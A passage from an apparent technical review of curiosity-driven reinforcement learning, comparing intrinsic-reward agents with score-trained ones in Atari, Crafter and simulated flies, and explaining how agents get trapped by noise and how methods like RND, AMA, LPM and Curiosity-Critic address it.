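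Burda and colleagues offer two possible reasons for a low score. The score may have little to do with what a curious agent explores, or the agent may explore inefficiently. The first is a problem with the reward and the second with the learning, and we can't tell from the score alone which is responsible. In *Pong*, the length of the games suggests the first, because the agent evidently learned something. The paper has no comparable measurement for *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

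### Agents trained on the score

Random play is easy to beat, so to measure how much agents lose without the task reward, one has to train some on the score and others on curiosity, in the same games for the same time. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) made this comparison in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, using three Atari games and 100 million frames per agent. They trained ICM and RND agents both with the bonus alone and with the score added, and a PPO agent on the score alone. The table shows the average score per time step over all of training.

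| Agent | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| ICM, bonus alone | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND, bonus alone | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| PPO, score alone | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| ICM, bonus and score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| RND, bonus and score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In *Breakout*, the agents trained only on curiosity, one using RND and the other ICM, both earned more points than the agent trained on the score. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers, they did about as well as random play and earned less than a quarter of the score-trained agent's points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score-trained agent did no better than random play because it almost never found any points. RND alone found some, as it did in the experiments with non-episodic returns, while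 ICM alone found none. Training on both RND and the score earned about twenty times as many points as RND alone.

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Each also averages over all of training, including the early period when every agent played badly. The large differences are still informative. An agent trained on curiosity alone can score as well as one trained on the task reward in a game where playing well keeps changing the screen, and it can score higher in a game where the other agent never manages to collect the task reward. It does badly where points are easy to find and come from repeating the same few actions.

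### Novelty along the path to success

Burda and colleagues were surprised that curiosity worked as often as it did. They attribute this to game designers, who, like architects, urban planners and gardeners, are good at guiding people through a series of experiences. Players who do well keep reaching something new, so the bonus and the score tend to rise together. Pathak and colleagues similarly remarked that the early levels of *Mario* teach skills the player needs in later ones.

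The explanation fits the contrast between *Breakout* and *Pong*. Each success in *Breakout* changes the wall for the rest of the game, while winning a point in *Pong* puts the ball back into play on a screen that looks much as it did at the start. The explanation also fits *Seaquest*, where sharks and divers keep appearing at random however well the player does.

However, Burda and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and they did not test it directly. A direct test would be to alter a game so that progress no longer leads to anything new, leave everything else the same, and retrain the agent. A less direct test is to train agents on curiosity alone in environments whose designers didn't lay out a route.

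### Crafter, a world without a route

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on *Minecraft* and the forerunner of Craftax. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only the few cells around it and a display of what it carries. It has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies, or it dies.

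Crafter measures progress by 22 achievements, such as drinking, collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. Some depend on others. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. But others are independent, and the map does not lead the player from one to the next as a *Mario* level does. Crafter therefore tests the game-design explanation, but imperfectly, because a person designed it too and every new tool makes something new possible.

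The success rate for an achievement is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. The Crafter score combines the rates as

S = exp[(1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

where sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. If an agent's rate for collecting diamonds rises from 0% to 1%, the sum grows by 0.69, but if its rate for collecting wood rises from 90% to 95%, the sum grows by only 0.05. The score suits curious agents, which may try something a few times and move on.

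Hafner trained every agent for one million steps, with ten runs per method. The return in the table is the average task reward per episode near the end of training. An agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, with small adjustments for health lost or regained.

| Agent | Reward it learned from | Crafter score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 1.6% | 2.1 |
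| RND | Bonus alone | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Plan2Explore | Bonus alone | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| Rainbow | Task reward | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| PPO | Task reward | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| DreamerV2 | Task reward | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| Human experts | Not applicable | 50.5% | 14.3 |

Both curious agents scored slightly higher than random play and far lower than the agents trained on the task reward. Plan2Explore's return only equalled that of random play, and RND's was lower. The comparison between Plan2Explore and DreamerV2 is the most useful, because Hafner built Plan2Explore on top of DreamerV2 and kept the same settings. DreamerV2, trained on the task reward with much the same learner and the same amount of experience, scored almost five times as high.

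The success rates for single achievements show what the curious agents did differently.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | PPO, task reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 30.3% | 92% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 66.1% | 100% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 21.1% | 100% |
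| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 66.7% | 67% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.5% | 73% |

Curious agents drank and collected wood much more often than random ones, and drank more often than the PPO agent that learned from the task reward. On rare occasions they collected coal, which requires several earlier steps. Hafner sees these results as an encouraging sign that a bonus alone can lead to meaningful behaviour.

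The curious agents also lost some easy achievements that random play unlocks by accident. A random agent sleeps and wakes in almost every episode, but RND did so in only 7.8% of its episodes, perhaps because sleeping offers little that is new. The curious agents gained some harder achievements but unlocked slightly fewer per episode than random play. Summing the success rates for all 22 achievements gives an average of about 2.3 per episode for random play, 2.1 for Plan2Explore and 1.9 for RND.

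This is roughly what the game-design explanation predicts, but the low scores may also be due to short training. The agents had only one million steps, while the RND agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had hundreds of times as much experience. A curious agent may need longer because it has to try everything, including things that lead nowhere. The Crafter results therefore show that agents trained on curiosity alone learned useful behaviour slowly in an open world, but not how much they would eventually learn.

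### Competition instead of curiosity

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI compared curiosity with competition between agents as ways of getting complex behaviour from a simple reward. They trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing boxes and ramps. The agents received no reward for using these objects. As the teams adapted to each other, they went through six distinct phases of strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over them.

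Baker and colleagues conclude that competition leads to behaviour that centres on far more "human-relevant skills" than intrinsic motivation does, and that it may scale better as environments become more complex. Because researchers have to decide which skills count as relevant to humans, Baker and colleagues also proposed testing agents on a set of separate tasks, and used them to compare hide-and-seek agents with curiosity-trained and untrained ones.

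Hide-and-seek has a task reward, so the experiment doesn't show that one reward-free method beats another, but it is relevant to the game-design explanation. Each time one team finds a strategy, the other faces a new and slightly harder problem, so competition creates the graded series of challenges that a game designer would otherwise have to build. A curious agent alone among boxes has no such series and can earn a bonus for moving a box into any unfamiliar position, though very few of those positions form a shelter.

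### Similarity to human play

People playing a new game don't only try to score points, so the score may be the wrong measure for a curious agent. Matusch and colleagues therefore also measured how closely agents resembled human players. They used the three Atari games and a *Minecraft* task in which the player collects wood. In each Atari game they compared the six agents in the table of Atari scores and a seventh that did nothing. In *Minecraft* they left out the two ICM agents. In total, the study covered 26 combinations of agent and game and about 2.1 billion steps of play.

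To make pictures comparable, the researchers shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They defined human similarity as the number of pictures that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. For example, if the humans saw pictures A, B, C and D, and the agent saw C, D, E, F, G and H, they share two of eight pictures, so the similarity is 0.25.

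They also calculated three intrinsic measures for each agent from the record of its play:

- Input entropy measures how widely and evenly the agent's experience spreads over different pictures. An agent that spends all its time on one picture has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among eight has ln 8, or about 2.1.
- Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reveals about which picture follows from each action.
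- Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next. It is zero if every action leads to the same picture.

They then calculated each measure's correlation with the score and with human similarity across the 26 combinations. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
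|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Game score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlate more strongly with similarity to human players than with the score. Input entropy and information gain also correlate more strongly with human similarity than the score does, while empowerment and the score correlate with it about equally. In *Seaquest*, for example, the PPO agent trained on the score earned about five times as many points as random play, but its similarity to human players was 0.0015, compared with 0.0031 for random play. RND trained on the bonus alone scored slightly worse than random play but had a similarity of 0.0035.

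Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards when the aim is an agent that behaves like a human player, but I think the evidence supports a more limited conclusion. The similarity measure compares pictures and ignores actions, so an agent could visit the same places as a human and do different things there. The measure also favours agents that explore widely, as input entropy does, so part of the correlation between the two may come from how they are defined. Input entropy still correlated more strongly than the score with a second measure of similarity, though the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.26.

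The human data are also limited, with about 250,000 frames per Atari game compared with 100 million for each agent. Matusch and colleagues note that they don't know what instructions the players received, which could have affected how much the players cared about points. And because they calculated the intrinsic measures after the data had been collected, the correlations don't show how an agent trained to maximise one of these measures would behave.

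*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared how children, adults and reinforcement-learning agents explored Crafter freely. Human progress in the game consistently correlated with entropy and empowerment. In both humans and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This suggests that seeing new things matters most at the start, and that later progress comes from gaining more control over the world. A novelty bonus directly rewards seeing new things but not gaining control.

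### Twenty reward-free agents and nine flies

Animals explore without anyone setting them a task, so an agent's behaviour can also be compared with theirs. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies with 20 intrinsic rewards, including ICM, RND, disagreement and Never Give Up, and no task reward. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. It trained for 50 million of these choices in an environment with obstacles and sources of smell.

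The researchers then turned off learning and copied an experiment by Brezovec and colleagues (2023), in which nine real flies, held by the head, walked on a floating ball in the dark. Each simulated fly did the same for nine 30-minute sessions. The real flies made 1,362 left turns and 2,424 right turns in total, about 14 per minute.

Nine of the 20 agents either never turned or turned in only one direction. RND made no turns. ICM made 14,997 turns and disagreement made 62,288, or about 230 a minute, and both turned only to the right. Their behaviour was nothing like a fly's. But an agent trained on a task reward for finding a smell also turned only to the right, so this failure isn't unique to curiosity. The test conditions may be part of the cause, because they lacked the light and smells that all the agents had trained with.

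The best match was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which does not reward novelty or surprise. At the start of each training episode, it gives the agent a random number from 1 to 50, called a skill. A second network tries to guess the skill from the agent's situation, and the agent earns more when the guess is more confident and correct:

reward = log q(z | x) + log 50

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true skill z in situation x. A network that can only guess at random gives it 0.02, and the reward is 0. If the network is certain and right, the reward is about 3.9. The agent therefore learns 50 ways of behaving that are easy to tell apart. In the terms of Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, this is closer to a competence-based reward than a knowledge-based one.

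Real flies differ widely in which way they prefer to turn. One made 140 left turns and 2 right, while another made 27 left and 543 right. DIAYN's nine sessions, each with its own skill, covered a similar range. In the real flies, activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test on DIAYN's network gave 82.1%. Never Give Up came closest to the flies, with 65.4%, but it turned less than once a minute.

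Kutscher and colleagues argue that flies, like DIAYN's skills, may each follow a fixed exploration strategy so that the population as a whole covers more ground. However, the raw signals from DIAYN's simulated body predicted the turns with 79.1% accuracy, so the network's internal activity added little. Part of the variation among the real flies may also come from small differences in how the experimenters mounted them on the ball. Each method also had only one training run, so an agent that spun to the right in this study might turn both ways in another.

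## Recognising and avoiding attraction to noise

An agent trained on curiosity alone can find something it will never learn to predict and stay near it for the rest of its training. A short calculation shows why this happens and what a remedy has to change.

### The trap in numbers

Suppose one room contains a coin that the agent can flip at every step, and the agent observes 0 for tails and 1 for heads. As with the lamp in the corridor, the squared error stays at 0.25 however often the agent flips the coin. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that flips the coin forever has a return of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25.

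Suppose a new room has a prediction error of 1 on the first visit, and the error halves with each visit. The room's total reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2, so one coin gives more reward than twelve new rooms.

The agent will still explore for a while. The first two steps in a new room give rewards of 1 and 0.5, while the coin would have given 0.5 in total over the same two steps. However, each step over familiar ground on the way there or back gives almost nothing, so the agent misses the 0.25 it would have got from the coin. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth making only if it involves fewer than four such steps. Early in training there is usually something new nearby. As the agent explores the rooms around it, the nearest new one gets further away and the coin becomes the better choice, so a run can start well and get stuck later.

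The reward can instead be learning progress, meaning the fall in the error. The coin's error is 0.25 before and after each flip, so flipping it gives no reward. The room's error falls by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, so visiting it gives a total reward of 1. The agent therefore has a reason to visit the room until it has learned what is there, and then to move on, but no reason to flip the coin.

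A model that is too simple also keeps making errors on sources that are not random. The digits of π, shown one after another on a screen, are perfectly predictable in principle, but a small network would predict them no better than the rolls of a ten-sided die.

### Noise the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM against noise in 2017. They replaced the same 40% of the VizDoom agent's picture with white noise at every step. The agent started 270 steps from the vest and earned a task reward for reaching it. ICM reached a perfect score. The version that predicts pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

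This noise was present wherever the agent went, so it could not attract the agent to any particular place, but it could still do harm. If each noisy pixel had a random brightness between 0 and 1, even the best prediction would have an average squared error of 1/12 per pixel. In a picture of 42 by 42 pixels, the noise would add about 59 to the total squared error at every step, which could easily hide the error caused by something worth noticing. The episodes also ended when the agent found the vest, so a large bonus at every step may have given the pixel agent a reason not to find it.

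ICM avoided the problem because white noise, like the lamp, doesn't help its inverse model identify the agent's action, so the encoder isn't trained to represent it.

### Noise the agent can trigger

Inverse-dynamics features leave out what the agent doesn't influence, but they can include random events that the agent triggers. Suppose the agent has a remote control, and each press switches a TV to one of ten channels at random. Without a press, the channel stays the same. The inverse model has to compare the channel before and after a step to recognise a press, so the encoder has to represent which channel is on. The forward model can't predict which channel a press will bring up. If the features were ten numbers, with a 1 for the current channel and a 0 for each of the others, the best prediction would be 0.1 for each number. The squared error would then be 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 at every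 press, however long the model trained.

Burda and colleagues tested the effect of a randomly changing TV in their large-scale study. They built a nine-room maze in the Unity game engine and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a task reward of 1 at the goal. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the goal. When a curiosity reward was added, they usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The TV drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long training.

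These agents also had a goal reward, which gives an agent that has reached the goal a few times a reason to leave the TV. The problem is probably worse for agents trained on curiosity alone, because they lack this incentive.

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues tested this case by training agents on the bonus alone in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with five runs per method. One extra action replaced the next game frame with copies of a photograph chosen at random from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Agents using pixel-based curiosity, inverse-dynamics features or RND all got stuck. Without the extra action, RND and inverse-dynamics features had done better than the pixel-based methods.

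In this test, a single feature distinguishing photographs from the game would have identified the action, so the encoder didn't need to tell the photographs apart. The forward model could have predicted that feature perfectly. The agents still got stuck, so training evidently did not produce features that simple.

### Traps that nobody added

Burda and colleagues did not notice any attraction to noise in the games of their large-scale study, so they built the maze. They did find it in *Montezuma's Revenge* when they compared RND with a bonus from a forward model trained on random features. The two agents differed only in the prediction problem, and both also learned from the game's score.

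The emulator used sticky actions, meaning that at random moments it repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use sticky actions so that agents can't succeed by memorising one exact sequence of button presses. Burda and colleagues found that by the end of training, the forward-model agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, sticky actions made it impossible to know whether the next step would take the agent into the other room.

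Suppose the emulator repeats the old action one time in four, and this decides whether the agent crosses the boundary between two rooms. If D is the squared distance between the features of the two possible pictures, the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 × D, or about 0.19 D. D is large at the boundary because the whole screen changes. Sticky actions cause the same uncertainty in the middle of a room, but D is tiny there because the two possible pictures are almost identical.

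The forward-model agent's average score at the end of training was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no bonus, so in this game the agent did worse with the forward-model bonus than with no bonus. In *Private Eye*, where a similar behaviour appeared, the forward-model agent scored 33 and RND 8,666. In *Venture*, the scores were close, at 1,712 for the forward-model agent and 1,859 for RND, so sticky actions do not severely weaken this bonus in every game.

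Mavor-Parker and colleagues found another natural trap in published videos of a curious agent playing *Bank Heist*, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained on inverse-dynamics curiosity alone kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

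Occasionally a bank reappeared on top of the car, which earned points. The share of the maze the car covered in each episode fell sharply as its score rose. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of the noise from the bonus, the car covered more of the maze but scored poorly. They ran each version three times.

By score alone, the stuck agent would have ranked above the one that explored. Most comparisons between curious agents and random play use the game's score, so a curious agent that beats random play may still be stuck.

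### How to spot a trap

An experimenter can look for three signs:

- **The bonus stays high and flat.** In an environment the agent can learn, the average bonus falls as the model improves and jumps when the agent reaches somewhere new. At the coin it stays at 0.25. The experimenter should record the bonus before normalisation, because rescaling can hide whether the error is falling.
- **Coverage is narrow.** The agent visits few places in each episode, or fewer than it did earlier.
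- **The same transitions keep recurring.** In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a record of the agent's position would show the same two rooms in alternation.

No single sign, such as repetitive behaviour, is enough to show that an agent is attracted to noise. Once the RND agent had collected the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that the bonus lasts longer in such dangerous states because the agent seldom experiences them. If so, the agent repeated these actions because the states were rare, not because they were noisy.

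Coverage can also shrink because the bonus has run out. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues continued training ordinary curious agents in *Mario*, the distance covered eventually fell in all three runs with inverse-dynamics features and in two of the three with pixels. They think the agents no longer had a reason to return to parts of the level they could already predict. When coverage is narrow, a high bonus suggests that the agent is trapped by noise, while a low bonus suggests that it has run out of things to learn.

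A more direct check is to collect the transitions the agent keeps repeating, train a fresh model on most of them and test it on the rest. The error on held-out coin flips will stay at 0.25 however many flips the model trains on, while the error for the skull should fall. If the error doesn't fall, the experimenter can try a larger model, in case the first was too simple. Another check is to remove the suspected source of noise, for example by switching off sticky actions, and train the agent again.

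### RND and pictures that never repeat

Sticky actions cause no lasting trouble for RND, because its predictor can learn both possible pictures at the boundary between two rooms, just as it can learn the lit lamp and the dark one. This works only if the pictures recur often enough for the predictor to learn them.

The photographs in the *Mario* and *Space Invaders* tests did not repeat often enough for the predictor to learn them. It could in principle have learned all 50,000 training images in the collection, but the agents got stuck long before that. They also got stuck when Mavor-Parker and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, which practically never repeat.

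*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) shows the effect more cleanly in a small experiment. An agent moves one cell at a time, with no task reward, through a 30 by 30 grid where each cell shows a pattern of 200 binary digits. A cell in the left half keeps its pattern on every visit, while a cell in the right half shows a new random pattern each time. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary. As it moves, a world model learns to predict the pattern from the cell's position.

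The researchers measured the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps and averaged it over five runs. A model that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 for every digit has an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

| Bonus | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 |
| RND, given the patterns | 6.842 |
| Visit count | 5.588 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 |
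| No bonus, random moves | 2.348 |
| RND, given the position | 2.220 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.736 |

When RND was computed from the patterns, the model learned almost nothing, because the agent spent its time among patterns it had never encountered. The model learned well when RND was computed from the position instead. An agent rewarded by RND therefore gets stuck on ever-new pictures unless the experimenter gives RND an input that leaves out the noise. The position was available in this grid, but an agent that learns from a screen usually has only the pictures.

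Random moves are a strong baseline here because, with no walls, a wandering agent easily reaches the learnable half. Visit counts and RND on positions both reward the agent for going to cells it has rarely visited, yet the error was 5.588 for counts and 2.220 for RND. This suggests that details such as how quickly a bonus fades also had a large effect, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

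### Ensembles

The disagreement bonus doesn't need an estimate of the noise, but it relies on its forward models' predictions converging on the average outcome. If each model learns to predict a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, from its own n flips, the variance across the models' predictions is about 0.25/n. That is 0.01 after 25 flips and 0.0025 after 100, while each model's squared error is still about 0.25.

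The models' predictions can only converge for situations they have learned from. A forward model's input includes the current picture, so if the agent is already looking at random dots, the input is new every time, and the predictions may keep differing. An ensemble also needs more computation, since the agent has to train and query several models instead of one.

### Subtracting the estimated noise

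Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single forward model with two outputs. For every pixel it predicts a value and also a variance, σ², which is meant to measure how random that pixel is. The bonus is the squared error minus the expected noise, averaged over the pixels:

bonus = average of (error² − ησ²)

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. They call agents that use this bonus aleatoric mapping agents, or AMA.

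The model learns both outputs by minimising

error²/(2σ²) + (λ/2) log σ²

A large σ² makes the first term small, and the second term keeps the model from raising σ² without limit. If the average squared error is E, the sum is smallest when σ² = E/λ. With λ = 1, the model learns a variance of 0.25 for the coin. With η = 1, the average reward from the coin is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, the researchers set η to 2. The coin's bonus is then −0.25, so the agent has a reason to avoid noise, not just ignore it. This gives a margin of safety, but it also penalises outcomes that are only partly random. If an outcome has an error of 0.5, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.25 is learnable, the bonus is 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, and the agent has no reason to learn the learnable part.

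The method assumes that σ² measures only the noise. But the model learns σ² from its own errors, so after a few visits to a new room, σ² may also include error that the model could still reduce by learning. The bonus would then disappear before the agent had learned the room. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation between noise and learnable error. They also note that the variance estimate may be unreliable for data unlike the model's training data, which is the kind of data a curious agent looks for.

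With the photograph action available, AMA did far better than the other agents in both games. Without that action, AMA nearly matched ordinary pixel-based curiosity, and RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than both. The researchers suggest combining the subtraction with better features, but in these two games they tested it only on pixels.

### Rewarding learning progress

Rewarding learning progress is difficult because the agent sees only one outcome at a time, which makes progress hard to measure. The simplest method compares the model's error on a transition before and after one training step on that transition.

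This version can still reward the agent for watching coin flips. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the coin lands on heads, and the training step moves the prediction to 0.6. The squared error on this flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent earns 0.09. But the model now predicts the coin slightly worse, because its average squared error over all flips has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. The agent earned the bonus because the model partly memorised the last flip. This may help explain why one-step learning progress did worse than random moves in the grid. Bhaskara and Wang attribute that result to the very noisy estimate that a single outcome gives.

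*Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduced Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, to deal with this (Hou, An and Du, 2025). LPM has a forward model, which the agent updates at regular intervals, and an error model. The error model receives a picture and an action, and predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. It trains on a short queue of recent errors, with 100 entries in one of the experiments. The bonus is

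bonus = g(x, a) − log(error²)

where g(x, a) is the error model's prediction of the earlier error, also as a logarithm, and error² is the current forward model's mean squared error on what happened next. For the coin, both terms are log 0.25, so the bonus is 0. Because the error model predicts an average over many outcomes, the agent earns nothing when the forward model merely memorises one of them.

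If the reward is the fall in the logarithm of the prediction error, a fall in error from 1 to 0.5 gives a reward of log 2, or 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.01 to 0.005. A room where the error halved on every visit would therefore give 0.69 each time until the model stopped improving. As a result, the agent may spend a long time improving predictions that are already good.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the forward model, and is zero only when that information gain is zero. They describe this relationship as monotone, but the lower bound guarantees only that informative experience receives some bonus, not that more informative experience receives a larger one.

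The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always leads to the same picture, while a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. A good bonus should eventually be the same for both. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps and differed between them until then.

The second test was a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, where agents explored with no task reward. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Over ten runs, LPM agents visited an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. Across these two versions and a third without noise, LPM averaged 1,347.6 positions, about 95 more than the next best method. LPM must therefore have visited about 1,269 positions without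 noise, 165 fewer than with the noisy wall. Noise shouldn't help an agent explore, so this difference may be due to chance, and it is larger than LPM's 95-position lead.

The third test used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited over five runs. These agents also had a task reward at three random points. In the noisy version, the agent could choose to freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of its true position and speed.

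| Method | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |

The collapse of inverse-dynamics features is expected when the agent triggers the noise itself. LPM lost the least coverage to noise, but disagreement covered more without it. With noise, LPM's lead of six bins is small compared with the reported spread of 14.6 in its results. The test's design also causes some of the loss, because the car stands still while the noise is on, so an agent that chooses the noise has fewer steps left to reach new bins.

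LPM's score also dropped only slightly in three Atari games with a photograph action. It fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and barely changed in *Ms. Pac-Man*. These agents learned from the game's score as well as the bonus.

### Are people drawn to noise?

The idea for LPM came partly from research on people. According to Hou and colleagues, a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues found that people monitor their learning progress as they explore and tend to choose what teaches them most. A person who did this consistently would soon lose interest in the coin. However, the finding doesn't show that randomness never holds people's attention.

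Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals how much irreducible uncertainty an animal expects. They propose testing this with a rodent running along a virtual corridor that has two zones. Responding in one zone always moves the animal to the same place, while responding in the other moves it to a random place. If they are right, the signal should fall over time in the predictable zone and stay high in the random one. They simulated both zones to make these predictions but did not run the experiment on animals.

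### Learning how much error will remain

The Curiosity-Critic method starts from how much the world model's predictions improve across everything the agent has experienced so far. Computing this directly would require re-testing the model on every past transition after each training step, but Bhaskara and Wang show that most of the terms cancel if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

For example, suppose the model's error on one transition is 1 when the agent experiences it, and later training reduces it to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.1. The improvements are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9, or 1 − 0.1. The errors in between make no difference, so the agent can earn the whole amount at the time of the visit:

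bonus = error now − error at the end of training

The agent can't know the error at the end of training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic takes the state and action as input and learns to predict the error that remains after each update of the world model. The bonus would be plain prediction error if the critic always gave 0, and one-step learning progress if it gave the error measured just after the latest update.

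With an accurate critic, the coin gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The new room gives 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, halving each time, for a total of 2. Plain prediction error gives the same total for the room, and learning progress gives half as much.

The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In the grid, its estimate for the noisy half came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random moves and 95.3% for an agent given the true noise level. The world model's final error was about 21% lower than with random moves.

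The method assumes that the error just after an update is a good guide to the error at the end of training. Early on, the model's errors are large everywhere, so the critic overestimates the noise even in learnable cells, and the bonus is too low where it should be high. Bhaskara and Wang argue that underestimates correct themselves, because the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data. Overestimates aren't corrected this way, because the agent has less reason to return.

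In the grid, the critic applied what it learned about one cell to others in the same row or column, which helped it do slightly better than a version that kept a separate estimate for each cell. It is unknown whether a critic can generalise in this way from raw game screens. Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles, because they limited the study to bonuses that need only one world model. They tested the method only on this grid and name Atari, VizDoom and simulated robots as the next step.

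When an agent also has a task reward, designers can rewrite the bonus so that it cannot change which policy is best for the task. This does not help an agent trained on curiosity alone, so its designer needs a bonus that does not reward noise.

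## Using the skills on a task

An agent trained on curiosity alone finishes with a policy, a record of its experience and, in some designs, a world model. The policy may do what a designer wants, but only by coincidence. To get a particular task done, researchers can then continue training the policy with the task reward, or train a new policy for the task inside the world model. They can also skip the separate exploration phase and train with the bonus added to the task reward from the start.

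| Approach | What carries over | When the task reward enters |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training the policy | The policy | When training on the task begins |
| Reuse the world model | The world model and the stored experience | When a reward predictor learns from the stored experience |
| Add the bonus to the task reward | Nothing, because there is only one training run | At the first step |

Suppose an agent has explored the five-cell corridor and now tends to walk to the far end. If the designer then rewards it for staying in the third cell, training has to undo the policy's tendency to walk past that cell. A world model doesn't need this correction, because its prediction that moving right from the second cell leads to the third is as useful for this goal as for reaching the exit.

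### Continuing to train the policy

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested whether curiosity-trained *Mario* agents could use their skills on new levels. They trained agents on Level 1-1, continued the training on Level 1-2 or Level 1-3 (a process called fine-tuning), and compared them with agents that started from scratch on the new level. The curiosity bonus was the only reward throughout, so the experiment tested whether learning to explore one level helps an agent explore another.

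On Level 1-2, the earlier training helped a lot with both random and inverse-dynamics features. On Level 1-3, it helped less with inverse-dynamics features and not at all with random ones. Burda and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a change from a daytime to a night-time colour scheme. They conclude that learned features seem to generalise better, but they tested only these two pairs of levels and call for more analysis.

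The 2017 ICM agent had already gone through a similar test. After training on the first level, its policy covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 32 on the second. The 2017 paper describes the second level as dark and the third as bright, while the large-scale study describes them the other way around. Both report that a change in appearance hurts performance.

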